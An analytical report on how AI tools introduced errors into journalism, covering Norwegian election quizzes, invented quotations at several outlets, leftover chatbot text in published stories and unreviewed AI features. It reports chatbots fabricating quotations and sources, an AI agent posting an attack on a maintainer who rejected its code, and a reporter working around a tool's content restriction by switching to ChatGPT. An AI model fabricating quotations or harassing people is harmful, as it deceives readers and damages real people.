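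The managers relied heavily on human review. Dagbladet's manager said that reporters must know the story they put into the AI and carefully review everything that comes out. But the managers at Dagbladet and VG also said that their organisations had to tolerate more AI errors while they experimented. VG tracked the share of its journalists using AI, which reached a record 60% during the election, and was aiming for 80%.

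NRK had hoped to look for misleading claims in TikTok videos but scaled the project down. Its manager explained that nobody could review 10,000 AI-generated fact checks by hand, any more than 10,000 videos. At five minutes each, the fact checks would take one person over 100 working days.

NRK's voter quiz went wrong for a related reason. NRK added more parties and questions because it expected AI to speed up the work, but it didn't yet know how much work checking would take. The quiz maker gave up the tool because of its errors, some of them serious. He still had to make the bigger quiz, which he called "an insane amount of work".

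TV2's student intern kept using her tools, and mostly followed up only on answers that looked wrong. Fluent software often gives bad answers that look fine, so her method, though sensible when errors are easy to spot, put the least effort into the errors that were hardest to see. Four or five errors got into the quiz, and the loaded phrase "working capital" would have got in too if an economics journalist had not read the draft.

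Reisjå and Løvlie chose to study an election because they assumed journalists are especially careful then, so errors that slip through during a campaign will probably slip through in ordinary weeks too. The TV2 case fits this reasoning badly. The intern believed she got the quiz because the experienced political journalists had other election work. In a quieter month one of them might have made it, or at least had time to check it.

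Meanwhile the newsrooms were telling readers less about their use of AI. In January 2025 all four required clear labels on AI-made content. By October Dagbladet had dropped its labels, saying AI was now involved in too many stages of writing, and VG had loosened its rule. Both instead put a link to general information under every article. None of the quizzes carried a label. VG's manager and Quinn in Cleveland have both compared AI to Microsoft Excel, which nobody discloses using, although Excel doesn't write the sentences around the numbers.

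Colleagues often lacked this information too. Dagbladet's quiz maker knew that others had checked his quiz but not whether they had used AI to do it. If the same model drafts a text and then helps to check it, the check may miss the draft's errors and so lose most of its value.

### Losing the ability to check

Reisjå and Løvlie argue that heavy use of AI can erode the expertise that newsrooms need to supervise it, which they call a Catch-22. Their argument starts from the economics journalist who spotted "working capital". For that to happen, the journalist needed time to read the quiz, the intern had to trust a colleague's judgment over the tool's wording, and the newsroom had to employ somebody who knew the tax debate.

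AI can weaken all of these conditions. Managers who adopt AI to save time may leave less time for reading colleagues' work. Journalists who don't know whether a colleague's opinion came from a chatbot have less reason to trust it. And if software does the routine work, fewer people learn the subject well enough to correct the software. For this last effect, Reisjå and Løvlie draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which pointed out that people lose skills they no longer practise.

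The interviews show AI standing in for expertise, but they do not show anyone getting worse at the job. The quiz makers at TV2, VG and Dagbladet had never made a quiz before and had little experience of political journalism. Nobody tested the journalists' skills at the start and again at the end, and ten months would be a short time in which to see a decline. The intern had never known much about economic policy, so her case does not show a loss of knowledge. The more immediate risk may be that newcomers do not learn the skills, while the older journalists who have them retire or lose their jobs.

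One staff member at Cleveland.com complained that AI deprives young journalists of on-the-job training. Quinn has suggested giving the AI rewrite role to reporters straight out of college so that they learn what makes a good story. They might well learn that from reading many drafts, but they would also be checking text about places and institutions they barely know, much like TV2's intern.

A reasonable reply to the Catch-22 argument is that the economics journalist brought subject knowledge to the quiz, and reporters gain such knowledge by reporting. If AI does the drafting and Drown spends the extra day with farmers in Lorain County, she should become better at spotting mistakes in a story about them. But this depends on employers letting reporters use the saved time for reporting. Layoffs can remove expertise much faster than lack of practice does. McClatchy's cuts in Tacoma, Washington,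 included the reporter who covered city hall and local schools, so there is now one fewer person likely to notice if an AI draft misdescribes a council vote there.

Better models could also make it matter less that reviewers catch fewer errors. If the share of faulty drafts fell tenfold while the catch rate dropped from 90% to 50%, a newsroom would publish half as many faulty stories as before. It would publish more only if reviewers' ability to catch errors declined faster than the software improved.

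### The Dutch interviews

Researchers in the Netherlands reached a more reassuring conclusion. *On Controlled Change* also draws on 13 interviews, with editors, journalists and innovation managers at Dutch news outlets and media companies. It describes journalists who actively manage the arrival of AI. They adapt guidelines to fit their ethical codes, try out tools to see whether they need them, and critically assess what the tools can do. On this view, journalists keep their professional authority by supervising AI output.

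Reisjå and Løvlie found much of the same behaviour in Norway. All four newsrooms had guidelines and training, and they shelved their election chatbots partly because the answers weren't accurate enough. Managers put quality ahead of novelty when a product was going to be released to the public under its own name. The errors came in through internal tools, which got less scrutiny, and in TV2's case through a job the newsroom had given to a beginner.

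The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The Dutch interviews are good evidence of how journalists understand their role and what rules they try to follow. But they can't show that the supervision works, because journalists can't mention errors they never noticed. People may also be inclined to describe themselves as in control of their profession.

The Norwegian study can show more about practice because it followed particular products and compared the managers' plans with the results. It shows that errors can get through a newsroom that has rules, training and a human reviewer. It can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because nine people described their own work and nobody audited the quizzes. Reisjå was on leave from NRK and had also worked at VG, which helped with access but could have biased the analysis. Løvlie had no ties to the interviewees.

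The study also did not compare the quizzes with earlier ones made by hand, which presumably had mistakes too. That comparison would be fairly easy. Norwegian outlets publish these quizzes before every national election and the party programmes are public, so researchers could check the 2021 and 2025 quizzes against the programmes and count the errors in each year.

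## How invented quotations reach print

Leila Atassi of Cleveland.com said quotations were what the newsroom's AI was most likely to get wrong. Between February and May 2026, readers and rival journalists exposed AI-invented quotations at the technology site Ars Technica, The New York Times and the Danish daily Berlingske, and in a newsletter by a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC. At Ars Technica and the Times, the reporters apparently wrote the articles themselves and used AI only on the source material.

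### Where the quotation marks come from

When a reporter gives a chatbot a speech and asks for verbatim extracts, the chatbot generates them one likely word at a time rather than copying the exact text, as copy and paste would. The extracts often match the speech, but nothing in the process guarantees it. Because the reporter asked for quotations, the chatbot may put quotation marks around a paraphrase.

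The extract then goes into the reporter's notes. Quotation marks in notes have traditionally meant that the reporter heard or read those exact words, and reporters rely on this when they return to the notes hours or days later. A line from a chatbot looks the same as a line the reporter copied from a source. Unless the reporter labelled it at the time, they can tell the two apart only by going back to the source.

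An invented quotation gains credibility as it moves toward print. The reporter puts it in the draft under a real person's name, perhaps with a link. A co-author assumes the reporter copied it correctly, and the desk editor assumes one of the authors did. By the time it reaches readers, several people have approved the quotation, but none of them has checked it against the source.

### Ars Technica, February 2026

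On Friday 13 February, Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular charting library for the programming language Python. Shambaugh had rejected a code change from what appeared to be an AI agent, software that carries out tasks on its own. A post attacking him then appeared on the agent's website. Benj Edwards, Ars Technica's senior AI reporter, and Kyle Orland, its senior gaming editor, shared the article's byline.

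Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* reprints a statement in which Edwards later explained what happened. He had been ill with Covid all week. On the Friday he was working from bed with a fever, adding material from a new blog post by Shambaugh to a draft from the day before. He tried an experimental tool, built on Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code, to extract "relevant verbatim source material" for his outline. A content restriction blocked the tool from processing the post because it described harassment. Edwards then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why the tool had failed.

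He had asked ChatGPT about a refusal and, by his account, "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version" of what Shambaugh had written. He did not explain how the paraphrase got from the chat into his outline. Because he had meant the outline to hold verbatim extracts, any paraphrase in it would have looked like a quotation. He did not compare the quotations with the blog post before putting them in the draft. He said Orland had "trusted me to provide accurate quotes".

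Before Edwards spoke up, Shambaugh suspected in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that a chatbot had failed to open his post and made something up, because his blog blocks AI agents from collecting its text. That now looks less likely, assuming that "the text" Edwards pasted was the post itself. A reporter can learn to distrust quotations from a page that a chatbot couldn't open, but it is harder to be suspicious when the chatbot has the whole post and the post is, as Aftermath points out, only a couple of pages long.

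Readers noticed that the quotations did not appear in the blog post the article linked to, and Shambaugh said Ars had never contacted him. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the site took the article down later the same Friday, and MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* says Ars posted a retraction that day. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates the removal two days later, which is probably when the editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, issued his fuller statement.

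In that statement, Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), Fisher called the episode "a serious failure of our standards" and said that a review of recent work had found no other cases. Ars also apologised to Shambaugh. By 28 February the site had changed Edwards's biography to the past tense, and Harrison Dupré confirmed in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Edwards had lost his job.

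Fisher said the article had broken Ars's firm rule against publishing AI-generated material unless it is clearly labeled and presented as a demonstration. Edwards insisted that he and Orland had written the text themselves and that the site's journalists had always respected the ban on AI-generated articles. He may well have believed this while he was working. The rule, as Fisher put it, concerns what Ars publishes, and a reporter who uses AI only to prepare notes could easily think that it doesn't apply. Orland said he had always followed the rule "to the best of my knowledge", and he could not have told from the draft that his co-author had broken it.

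### Taking the quotation marks away

Edwards described his error as a paraphrase that turned into a quotation. If that was the only problem, removing the quotation marks should leave a true sentence.

The Ars article roughly passes this test. It falsely quoted Shambaugh as writing that AI agents can "research individuals, generate personalized narratives, and publish them online at scale". In his follow-up post, Shambaugh warned of "targeted harassment, personal information gathering, and blackmail at scale". The invented quotation is blander, and he was entitled to his own words, but it would have given readers a fair idea of what worried him.

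The New York Times made a worse mistake in April, in an article reporting that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, had secured a majority after members of the opposition Conservatives joined his party. The article quoted the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, as saying in a March speech that the "turncoats" should "resign their seats tonight and run in a by-election tomorrow". He had not said this. The Times later replaced the line with a real quotation from an April speech, in which Poilievre said that when a member switches parties, "constituents should be able to petition to throw them out".

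The real quotation is calmer and makes a different proposal. Poilievre suggests giving voters a new power over anyone who switches, whereas in the invented quotation he demands that particular politicians resign at once. Even without quotation marks, the original sentence would have reported a demand for which the Times had no source.

For *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, Cyca (2026) obtained an explanation from the newspaper. The reporter, Canada bureau chief Matina Stevis-Gridneff, had used AI to find Poilievre's most recent public remarks. The tool returned links to a video of a speech and what looked like quotations transcribed from it, but these were the AI's own summary in the form of a transcript. If Poilievre gave the April speech before the article ran, the tool had also failed to find his most recent remarks.

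The links probably made matters worse. Having the source one click away seems to have reassured the reporter. But checking a quotation against a video takes longer than checking it against a text, because nobody can search a recording for a phrase without an accurate transcript, and the one the tool gave her was inaccurate.

Berlingske's case involved both a small distortion and outright invention. In May 2026 the paper ran an article about a report by Denmark's Economic Council, a body of independent economists, on whether it makes more economic sense to purify drinking water or to ban pesticide spraying. B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026), an agency story in a sister paper, prints the false quotation from the report beside the correct one. Both state that purification would have to become very cheap before it was preferable to a ban, but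 Berlingske's version omitted the economists' qualification "despite uncertainty about both estimates".

A human writer trimming a long sentence could have made the same cut, though an honest one would have marked the omission. Without the missing phrase, readers could not tell how confident to be in the conclusion. Someone checking the quotation quickly could also miss this kind of error, because the report contains almost the same sentence.

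The article also quoted three professors. Journalists at the rival daily Information could not find two of them, Lars Mogensen and Anne Kjær Nielsen. A researcher called Hans Estrup Andersen exists, but he works at Aalborg University, not the Technical University of Denmark as Berlingske had written, and he had not spoken to the paper. When a source doesn't exist, removing the quotation marks still leaves a false statement about that person's views.

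Aarli-Grøndalen (2026) reports in *Berlingske-journalist suspendert etter funn av oppdiktede sitater* that the journalist used one of Berlingske's internal AI tools in breach of its guidelines. The editor-in-chief, Tom Jensen, said that the paper does not allow AI to write its articles and requires a journalist to work through whatever its tools produce. He conceded that the journalist had clearly followed neither rule.

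The paraphrase defence matters most in the case of Peter Vandermeersch, who edited NRC for nine years and later ran the Irish division of the publisher Mediahuis. In October 2025 he became Mediahuis's "Journalism and Society" fellow and started a newsletter about the press. *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake* (DutchNews, 2026) reports that NRC found false quotations in 15 of his 53 pieces. *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (Desmarais, 2026) puts the number of false quotations in the dozens.

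In *I am admitting my mistake*, Vandermeersch wrote that he had summarised reports with ChatGPT, Perplexity and a Google tool, and then "worked from those summaries, trusting they were accurate". As a result, he wrote, he had put words into people's mouths that he should have presented as paraphrases, and some of the quotations reflected his own interpretation of what people had said.

One of the people he misquoted rejected this account in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), arguing that nobody can paraphrase words that do not exist. Vandermeersch had quoted eight commentators, academics and journalists from a CJR project on the future of journalism, but none of the quotations appeared in it. The writer also searched at length for any occasion when they might have mentioned "immersive knowledge" and found none.

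That objection seems right for these eight people, but his explanation may hold for other posts, where a report did contain something close to the quotation. An outlet can correct a paraphrase printed as a quotation by restoring the speaker's words, as the Times tried to do with Poilievre. For the eight commentators, there were no original words to restore, and any argument that Vandermeersch had built on their supposed agreement lost its support too.

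### Five rounds of editing

Even extensive editing can miss faulty quotations. Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and truth, was published in May 2026. In *I wrote The Future of Truth*, Rosenbaum (2026) describes five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, during which editors and proofreaders questioned his claims and challenged his citations. The published book still contained 26 quotations that did not hold up.

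Rosenbaum is defending his own reputation, so his account of how hard everyone worked deserves some caution. If each round had been an independent check that caught 70% of the faulty quotations, only 0.3^5, or about 0.24%, would have survived all five. For 26 to survive, the manuscript would have needed nearly 11,000 faulty quotations at the start, and the book has only a little over 400 citations. If it started with 52 and half survived, each round caught about 13% of those remaining.

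The five rounds were evidently poor at finding this type of error. That makes sense if the editors, like CNET's, were mostly editing the text and not verifying it. Rosenbaum reports that the early hallucinations were easy to catch because they came with web addresses that led nowhere or quotations with no source. "Some of the errors that read cleanly survived," he writes. One was a remark attributed to the technology journalist Kara Swisher, who never made it.

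Editing can also create false quotations. Rosenbaum used AI to refine his language as well as to summarise documents, and he writes that it "fixed" some of the quotations. A language model that rewrites a whole paragraph may change the words inside quotation marks, which a human editor would know to leave alone, and the altered version will probably read better than what the speaker said. A publisher that had checked every quotation at the start would therefore need to check them all again after the last rewrite.

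The four thousand tracked changes show that people worked hard on the manuscript, but the publisher couldn't tell from them how often anyone opened a source. For that, it would have needed a separate record listing each quotation, the original passage, and the name of whoever compared the two.

Rosenbaum's essay contains a small example of how natural the habit has become. To clarify OpenAI's position on truth, he asked ChatGPT and printed its answer as a quotation. He credited the quotation to ChatGPT and may have copied it exactly, but it is still poor evidence of the company's position.

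The freelance critic Alex Preston used AI to write parts of a book review that ran in the Times in early 2026, and the tool put in material from a Guardian review of the same book. Unlike the invented quotations, these words were real, but Preston's review presented another critic's writing as his own. Polishing doesn't help here either, because a good critic's sentence is likely to be one of the better ones in the draft, and an editor has good reason to leave it in.

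### What an editor could have seen

The Ars quotations were the easiest to check. The article linked to Shambaugh's blog, so an editor could have opened the post and searched it for a few words from each quotation. Each search would have taken well under a minute, and finding no match would have been a clear warning. *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes*, a post at Pixel Envy, asks whether Ars really had no step for checking quotations against their sources. If it did have one, nobody has explained why it failed to catch these.

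An editor who had read Shambaugh's blog might also have noticed a difference in style. The article quoted him as writing that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". His own posts are much more direct, and he opened the follow-up by describing "an extremely weird past few days". But plenty of people write stiffly about serious subjects, and editors don't have time to question every dull quotation.

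The Poilievre quotation, by contrast, was vivid, partisan and suited to the day's news. An editor who doubted it would have had to search his speeches, as a reader named Iris did the day after publication. She could not find the remark in the March speeches and asked the reporter on Bluesky, a social network, where it came from.

An editor can confirm a real quotation with a link and a time in the recording, but proving that a quotation is false may require searching every speech the politician gave that month. Asking the reporter for the link and the time takes the editor far less time. Stevis-Gridneff had a link to a video, so the request would have sent her to look in it for a quotation that was not there.

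At Berlingske, an editor could have looked up each professor in the staff directory of the university named in the article. All three searches should have failed, even the one for Andersen, because the real Andersen works elsewhere. A general web search would have been less reliable, because it would have found the real Andersen and might have reassured the editor. Only a call or email to him would have confirmed that he hadn't given an interview. To notice the missing phrase about uncertainty, the editor would have had to read the original sentence in the report closely.

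Vandermeersch published through a newsletter and may have had no editor to question him, since neither his admission nor the CJR article mentions one. Anyone who searched the CJR project for the eight names would have had good reason to stop the post. To spot the overlap between Preston's review and the Guardian piece, an editor would have needed to remember that piece or use a plagiarism checker, and CNET found that a checker can miss a passage if the AI has changed enough of the words.

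Rosenbaum's editors had one clear chance to catch the problem, because one of the faulty quotations was attributed to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. An editor can't confirm an anonymous source with a directory or a search, and has to ask the author who it was and how the author knows. Benjamin Mullin, a media reporter at The New York Times, asked Rosenbaum for a citation five days after publication, and his questions led to a front-page story.

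In most of these cases, a desk editor could have caught the error, but only by checking the draft against a post, a directory or a recording. Desk editors rarely do that for a colleague they trust. Before AI, a false quotation got into a reporter's notes only if the reporter misheard a line or deliberately invented one. Now it can also happen when the reporter has done neither.

### "The reporter should have checked"

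The Times said in its correction that the reporter "should have checked the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned", according to CJR. Edwards, Vandermeersch and Rosenbaum all said much the same about themselves. The reporter's responsibility is hard to dispute, since the reporter knows which lines came from a chatbot, usually has the source to hand and can check them before anyone else relies on them.

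It explains much less about why the check didn't happen. Edwards blamed illness and hurry, and Cyca thinks the wording of the Times correction also suggests haste. Haste is a weaker explanation for Vandermeersch, whose false quotations were spread over 15 posts and who described himself as enthusiastic about the tools and keen to experiment. General carelessness doesn't explain every case either. An outside consultant reviewed the Berlingske journalist's other articles since the start of the year and found only small errors in four of them, none connected with AI. The journalist returned to work in June.

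Automation complacency is probably one reason invented quotations reach print. If a tool gets one in 50 quotations wrong, a reporter who stops checking will print about one false quotation in every 50, and will learn about it only if somebody complains. A better tool can make the complacency worse, because reporters go longer between errors. At one error in 500, a reporter might go a year without a problem and come to believe the tool is safe.

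Knowing about hallucinations did not protect these writers. Edwards covered AI for a living, and Rosenbaum had written a book on how it distorts the truth. Vandermeersch had repeatedly warned colleagues about this mistake and argued for human oversight. He wrote that language models produce "irresistible quotes", which describes the danger well because the invented line is what the writer hoped somebody would say. Knowing that chatbots invent things doesn't help a writer identify which quotations are invented.

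These cases show that experience alone does not prevent false quotations, but they don't show that experts are more prone to them than anyone else. A false quotation is more newsworthy when the reporter covers AI than when the reporter covers parks, and prominent writers have more readers who might notice one. Nobody has counted how many experienced journalists use the same tools and check every line.

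The Times's explanation also leaves out the editors. Its AI policy, as Cyca quotes it, requires that any use of generative AI "must begin with factual information vetted by our journalists" and that editors review the result. Stevis-Gridneff instead got the supposed facts from the AI and should have vetted them afterwards. If an editor did review the quotation, the review failed to catch that it was invented, and the Times did not mention this in its correction.

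Cyca also complains about who is punished for these errors. The Times said that Preston would not write for it again but announced no penalty for its bureau chief. Cyca argues that dropping a freelancer lets a publication appear strict without examining its own processes. In the week of 12 May, the paper reminded its freelancers that they must not submit AI-generated material, a reminder that would not have prevented an error by a member of staff. A spokesperson told CJR that the message had nothing to do with recent events.

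Some critics would rather keep generative AI out of this work altogether. In The Irish Times' *Once one of the most influential people in Irish media* (2026), the columnist Fintan O'Toole argues that an AI-generated article is phoney even when it is accurate, because the journalist doesn't really know whether it is true. This is a good argument against printing a chatbot's account of what somebody said, but a weaker one against using a chatbot to find the speech if the journalist then watches it.

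Łukasz Koterba worked in roughly that way on *Sztuczna, kusząca, niebezpieczna. Fascynacja AI pogrążyła byłego naczelnego dziennika w Holandii*, a long Press.pl article about Vandermeersch. He told readers that he had asked Claude and ChatGPT to help find statements and documents, but had checked everything at the source and transcribed his interviews himself. Stevis-Gridneff also used AI to find a speech. If she had taken Poilievre's words from the video instead of the tool's answer, she would not have had to remember to check them separately.

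## Text published without anyone reading it

Several outlets have mistakenly published leftover chatbot text, meaning a chatbot's remarks to its user, in stories or posts. An editor can miss an invented quotation even after several readings, but these remarks are much easier to spot because they obviously don't belong in a news story. The most likely explanation is that nobody read the final version. Other outlets have told readers that a human had reviewed the text when apparently no one had, and some have built features that publish AI text before anyone on the staff sees it.

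### Leftover chatbot text

In November 2025 the Pakistani daily Dawn printed a business story headlined "Auto sales rev up in October". The Singaporean news site Mothership (2025) reproduces the last paragraph, an offer to create "an even snappier 'front-page style' version" of the article. The paragraph ended with the question "Do you want me to do that next?"

Tobitt lists more cases from 2026. On 13 May The Telegraph, a British broadsheet, published a story about Donald Trump's dealings with Xi Jinping. About halfway down, a paragraph introduced "two additional subheads" to "maintain that authoritative, broadsheet pace". The Telegraph soon deleted it and declined to comment. In July Marie Claire Australia published an article on the new film of *The Odyssey* that included a sentence recommending a wording as "a little tighter and more magazine-style". The same month Bristol Live, a British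 local news site, published a Facebook post that ended with an offer to write alternative headlines.

A rough calculation shows how strongly a leftover remark in a published story suggests that nobody read the story first. Suppose a newsroom's editors read 90% of its stories before publication and remove 95% of the leftover remarks in the stories they read. Of 1,000 stories containing one, 100 are published unread, and editors miss the remark in another 45. So nobody read 100 of the 145 stories published with a remark, or 69%, even though editors read most stories. If editors remove 99% of the remarks, the share rises to 92%.

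The facts in the stories may still be right, including all of Dawn's sales figures. But a newsroom that missed a whole paragraph addressed to its reporter would probably have missed a wrong digit too.

Leftover chatbot remarks probably reveal only a small part of the AI text that is published unread. Chatbots don't always add a remark, and a user who copies only the article leaves it out. An outlet could easily set its publishing system to block phrases such as "Would you like me to", which would spare it some embarrassment. But the stories would still go out unread, and readers would lose one of their few ways of finding out.

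### Pasted in after the last edit

Somebody may have read and approved the whole story before a colleague pasted in the chatbot's text. In that case, the newsroom would be at fault for letting staff change a story after the final edit without another review.

This fits The Telegraph's story quite well. Production staff often add subheads late, to break up a finished article. Someone who asked a chatbot for two more subheads could have copied its introductory sentence along with them. An editor might have read all of the reporting before those subheads were added.

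It fits Dawn less well. The chatbot's offer of another version suggests it had just rewritten the entire article, so the newsroom would have needed to reread all of it. Dawn said in an editor's note that the report was "originally edited using AI", against its policy, and had carried "some junk". A reader copied the note into *Pakistani newspaper mistakenly prints AI prompt with the article*, a forum discussion started by wg0. The story also appeared in print, where somebody normally has to fit the text to the page, and that person apparently made room for the extra paragraph without reading it.

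Marie Claire Australia published an article that still contained a chatbot's remark recommending "embracing his villain era" over "stepping into his villainous arc". The rest of the article used neither phrase, but an earlier paragraph described the actor Robert Pattinson as "embracing a more villainous turn". After the remark was written, the chatbot may have reworked that sentence in a later answer, or a person may have edited it closely without reading the paragraph below.

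Bristol Live published a social media post with part of a chatbot's reply to its user left in. The leftover text began "Since you didn't include specific instructions with this text", and the chatbot went on to explain that it had rewritten the story "based on our previous tasks". The user seems to have pasted in a story without typing a request, got back the usual kind of post and published it, which suggests the routine had become automatic. There may never have been a second reader for social media posts.

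According to Tobitt, an April 2026 article on Space Daily, a space news site, opened with the words "Now I have all the verified sources I need." The next sentence was a plan to write the article with "exactly 4-5 inline hyperlinks to real, verified URLs". These are working notes from before the drafting began, which a late paste can't easily explain. Anyone who had opened the article to check it would have seen them first.

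Publishing systems usually record who changed a story and when, so the outlets could find out which explanation is right. If text is being pasted in after an editor approves a story, the newsroom could send the story back to an editor after any later change, but that wouldn't help a newsroom where nobody reads the story in the first place.

The outlets' public responses mostly address whether the AI use was allowed, not how the text got published. Dawn regretted a breach of its policy and said it was investigating. Marie Claire Australia removed the article, but its publisher, Are Media, told the news site Crikey that the reporter had used AI to refine the wording, which its policy permits, and that there had been "no breach". Are Media also said that its journalists edit what it publishes, but did not explain how they missed the sentence.

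### Reviews that outlets promised

Leftover text is embarrassing partly because readers assume that somebody checks the news. Some outlets have promised them a check. Elle in Belgium did so in the notice on its AI test articles, although an executive had admitted that nobody reviewed them. If staff reviewed them after the broadcaster VRT asked, the notice needs a date, because anyone reading it now will assume that the review came before publication. The Chicago Sun-Times was more open about a supplement it had bought from outside. In a statement quoted by Tobitt, it said the supplement went into the paper "without review from our editorial team".

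Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, report that Space Daily's owner, Brown Brothers Media, buys established specialist sites and fills them with AI-generated articles to attract readers through Google. By their count, the company publishes many thousands of these articles a month. In 2025 it claimed more than 50 million page views a month across its network.

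Brown Brothers Media's *Editorial Guidelines* (version dated April 2026) describe a process in which a writer researches and drafts an article, an editor reviews it for accuracy, clarity and tone, and a separate check confirms that the links work and the sources are correctly attributed. Under the guidelines, editors "substantially rewrite and verify" AI drafts, and every article is "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human editor before publication". That same month, Space Daily published an article that opened with the chatbot's notes, so any editor who approved it did so without properly reviewing it.

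Tangermann (2026), in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer*, found that Space Daily had credited articles to two people who do not exist: "Dr. Katherine Chen", supposedly a former engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and "Dr. James Whitfield", supposedly a medical researcher at the European Space Agency. The European agency confirmed that it had no record of Whitfield. The company conceded that before May 2026 its sites had used bylines that "did not identify real people", some with false credentials, and said that this "was wrong".

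The invented experts are a problem for checking as well as for honesty. The drafts had no writer to check them, so the company's editors would have had to do that themselves, as CNET's editors had to.

In May, Brown Brothers Media revised the guidelines. It dropped the description of separate stages and the promise to rewrite AI drafts substantially, but now said that human editors "review, fact-check, and approve all content prior to publication". A separate, undated company statement, signed by co-founder Justin Brown, is vaguer. It makes editors "responsible for final publication decisions", which they could be without having read the article.

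In September the company told Futurism that "today" human editors are responsible for reviewing and approving articles before publication. The April guidelines had already promised this, though the statement made it sound new. Futurism reported that the sites still appeared to be publishing fully AI-generated articles, including personal essays, now under bylines such as "Space Daily Editorial Team". Other articles carried the names of apparently real people, who were credited with an unbelievable number of stories a week and whose biographical details sometimes differed between articles.

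Brown Brothers Media may have had enough staff to give every article at least a quick reading, which would easily have caught Space Daily's first sentence. The company's *Our Publications* lists 13 publications and more than 25 editors and writers. If the network published 5,000 articles a month, 25 people would each have 200 to review, or nine to ten per working day. That leaves about 50 minutes per article if they did nothing but review, or 25 minutes if the network published 10,000 articles a month.

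The written policy still had some value to the company. In July 2026 the ratings site Media Bias/Fact Check rated Space Daily "High" for factual reporting. The site's entry, *Space Daily* (Van Zandt, 2026), listed the outlet's "transparent editorial standards" and disclosed AI workflow among the reasons, along with the absence of failed fact checks. The rating did not rest on the policy alone, because Van Zandt also checked science articles and found them sourced and consistent with mainstream science. But outsiders who read the policy cannot watch whether the editors follow it.

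Harrison Dupré and Christian's *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (2026) reports that the company stopped publishing less than two weeks after the investigation came out. One of its sites, Silicon Canals (2026), updated its policy on 19 October. Under the updated policy, AI "may produce much of an initial draft", and a team member reviews and approves every article. A named byline now means "the person who approved publication under that name". This is more candid than crediting a false expert, though most readers will still assume the named person wrote the article.

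### Features built to publish unchecked

The Los Angeles Times introduced Insights, an AI feature for opinion columns, commentary and reviews, in March 2025. According to B&T, an Australian trade publication, the software summarised the main ideas and presented alternative viewpoints. The paper's owner, Patrick Soon-Shiong, called it "the next evolution of the LA Times".

One of the pieces was Gustavo Arellano's 25 February column on the centenary of Anaheim's removal of Ku Klux Klan members from its city council. Arellano argued that the city should not forget the Klan's role in its history. The software added, under the heading "Different Views on the Topic", that local historical accounts occasionally present the 1920s Klan as a product of "white Protestant culture" responding to social change, "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat".

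Ryan Mac, a reporter at The New York Times, drew attention to the note on Bluesky. UTS (2025), an Australian university, says people took it as sympathy for the Klan and some cancelled their subscriptions. The LA Times removed Insights from the column a day after the launch, according to TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK*, but kept the feature elsewhere. TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter* reports that Insights was still in use in April and that a separate "bias meter" Soon-Shiong had wanted never launched.

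A fact-checker might have passed the note because it was not plainly false. The software attributed the view to other people, and a careful reader could take "minimizing its ideological threat" as a criticism of them. But the feature was designed to supply an opposing view, and an opinion editor would probably have asked why a column about remembering the Klan needed one.

Bloomberg used AI for a narrower task, summarizing articles it had already written, so the correct information was always in the source text. The New York Times reported in March 2025 that Bloomberg had still had to correct at least three dozen of the summaries since the start of the year. An error rate can't be calculated from that figure without the number of summaries published, and the figure excludes any mistakes Bloomberg had not found.

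In 2023 Gannett, an American newspaper chain, tried automating some of its sports reports, which seem an even safer choice because a computer can build one from the score and a few other facts. Fortune (2023) named Gannett alongside CNET as a company whose AI experiments had gone awry that year.

Harrison Dupré reports that under Quartz's previous owner, G/O Media, its "Quartz Intelligence Newsroom" moved from standardised updates on company earnings to full news stories, which were riskier. A disclaimer at the foot of each article warned of likely errors. One story gave the wrong reason why the astronauts Suni Williams and Butch Wilmore were still on the International Space Station. Harrison Dupré notes that the failure of Boeing's Starliner spacecraft had stranded them there for months. The format of an earnings update, with a slot for each figure, doesn't prevent errors when the software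 has to explain why something happened.

### The Washington Post's podcasts

The Washington Post had an unusually clear warning. In December 2025 it launched "Your Personal Podcast", which uses the paper's journalism to make an audio programme for each user. The media newsletter Status reports that the Post created it with the company Eleven Labs.

The Post launched the product even though testers had rated between 68% and 84% of its scripts unpublishable over three rounds, according to an internal review that Semafor saw and described in *‘Iterate through’*.

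Within 48 hours, staff were reporting mistakes. Semafor's *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* describes mispronunciations, invented quotations, misattributed quotations, and commentary that presented a source's opinion as the paper's own position. Karen Pensiero, the head of standards, told colleagues that the errors were "frustrating". One staff member asked, "What are the guardrails to ensure accuracy in this podcast?"

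The test results may overstate how many scripts were unfit to publish, because testers were told to fail a script when in doubt and the aim was to collect as many problems as possible. The pass-or-fail marks also don't distinguish a mangled surname from a fabricated quotation. But even if half the failed scripts in the best round were good enough to publish, the failure rate would only fall from 68% to 34%. At that rate, someone who listened to one episode each weekday would have a 13% chance (0.66^5) of getting through the week without a faulty one, assuming that the software had not improved before the launch and that faults were spread evenly.

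The product team treated the errors as normal for a test version and said it would keep working through them. Briefly's *Washington Post Says It Will Continue AI-Generating Error Filled Podcasts*, a digest of press coverage, quotes the team's reminder that the podcast was "currently in Beta". NPR's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI to create personalized podcasts* (2025) reports that a note in the app advised listeners to "verify information" against the source material. The union said it was concerned about the product and its rollout.

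### Labels and quick corrections instead of review

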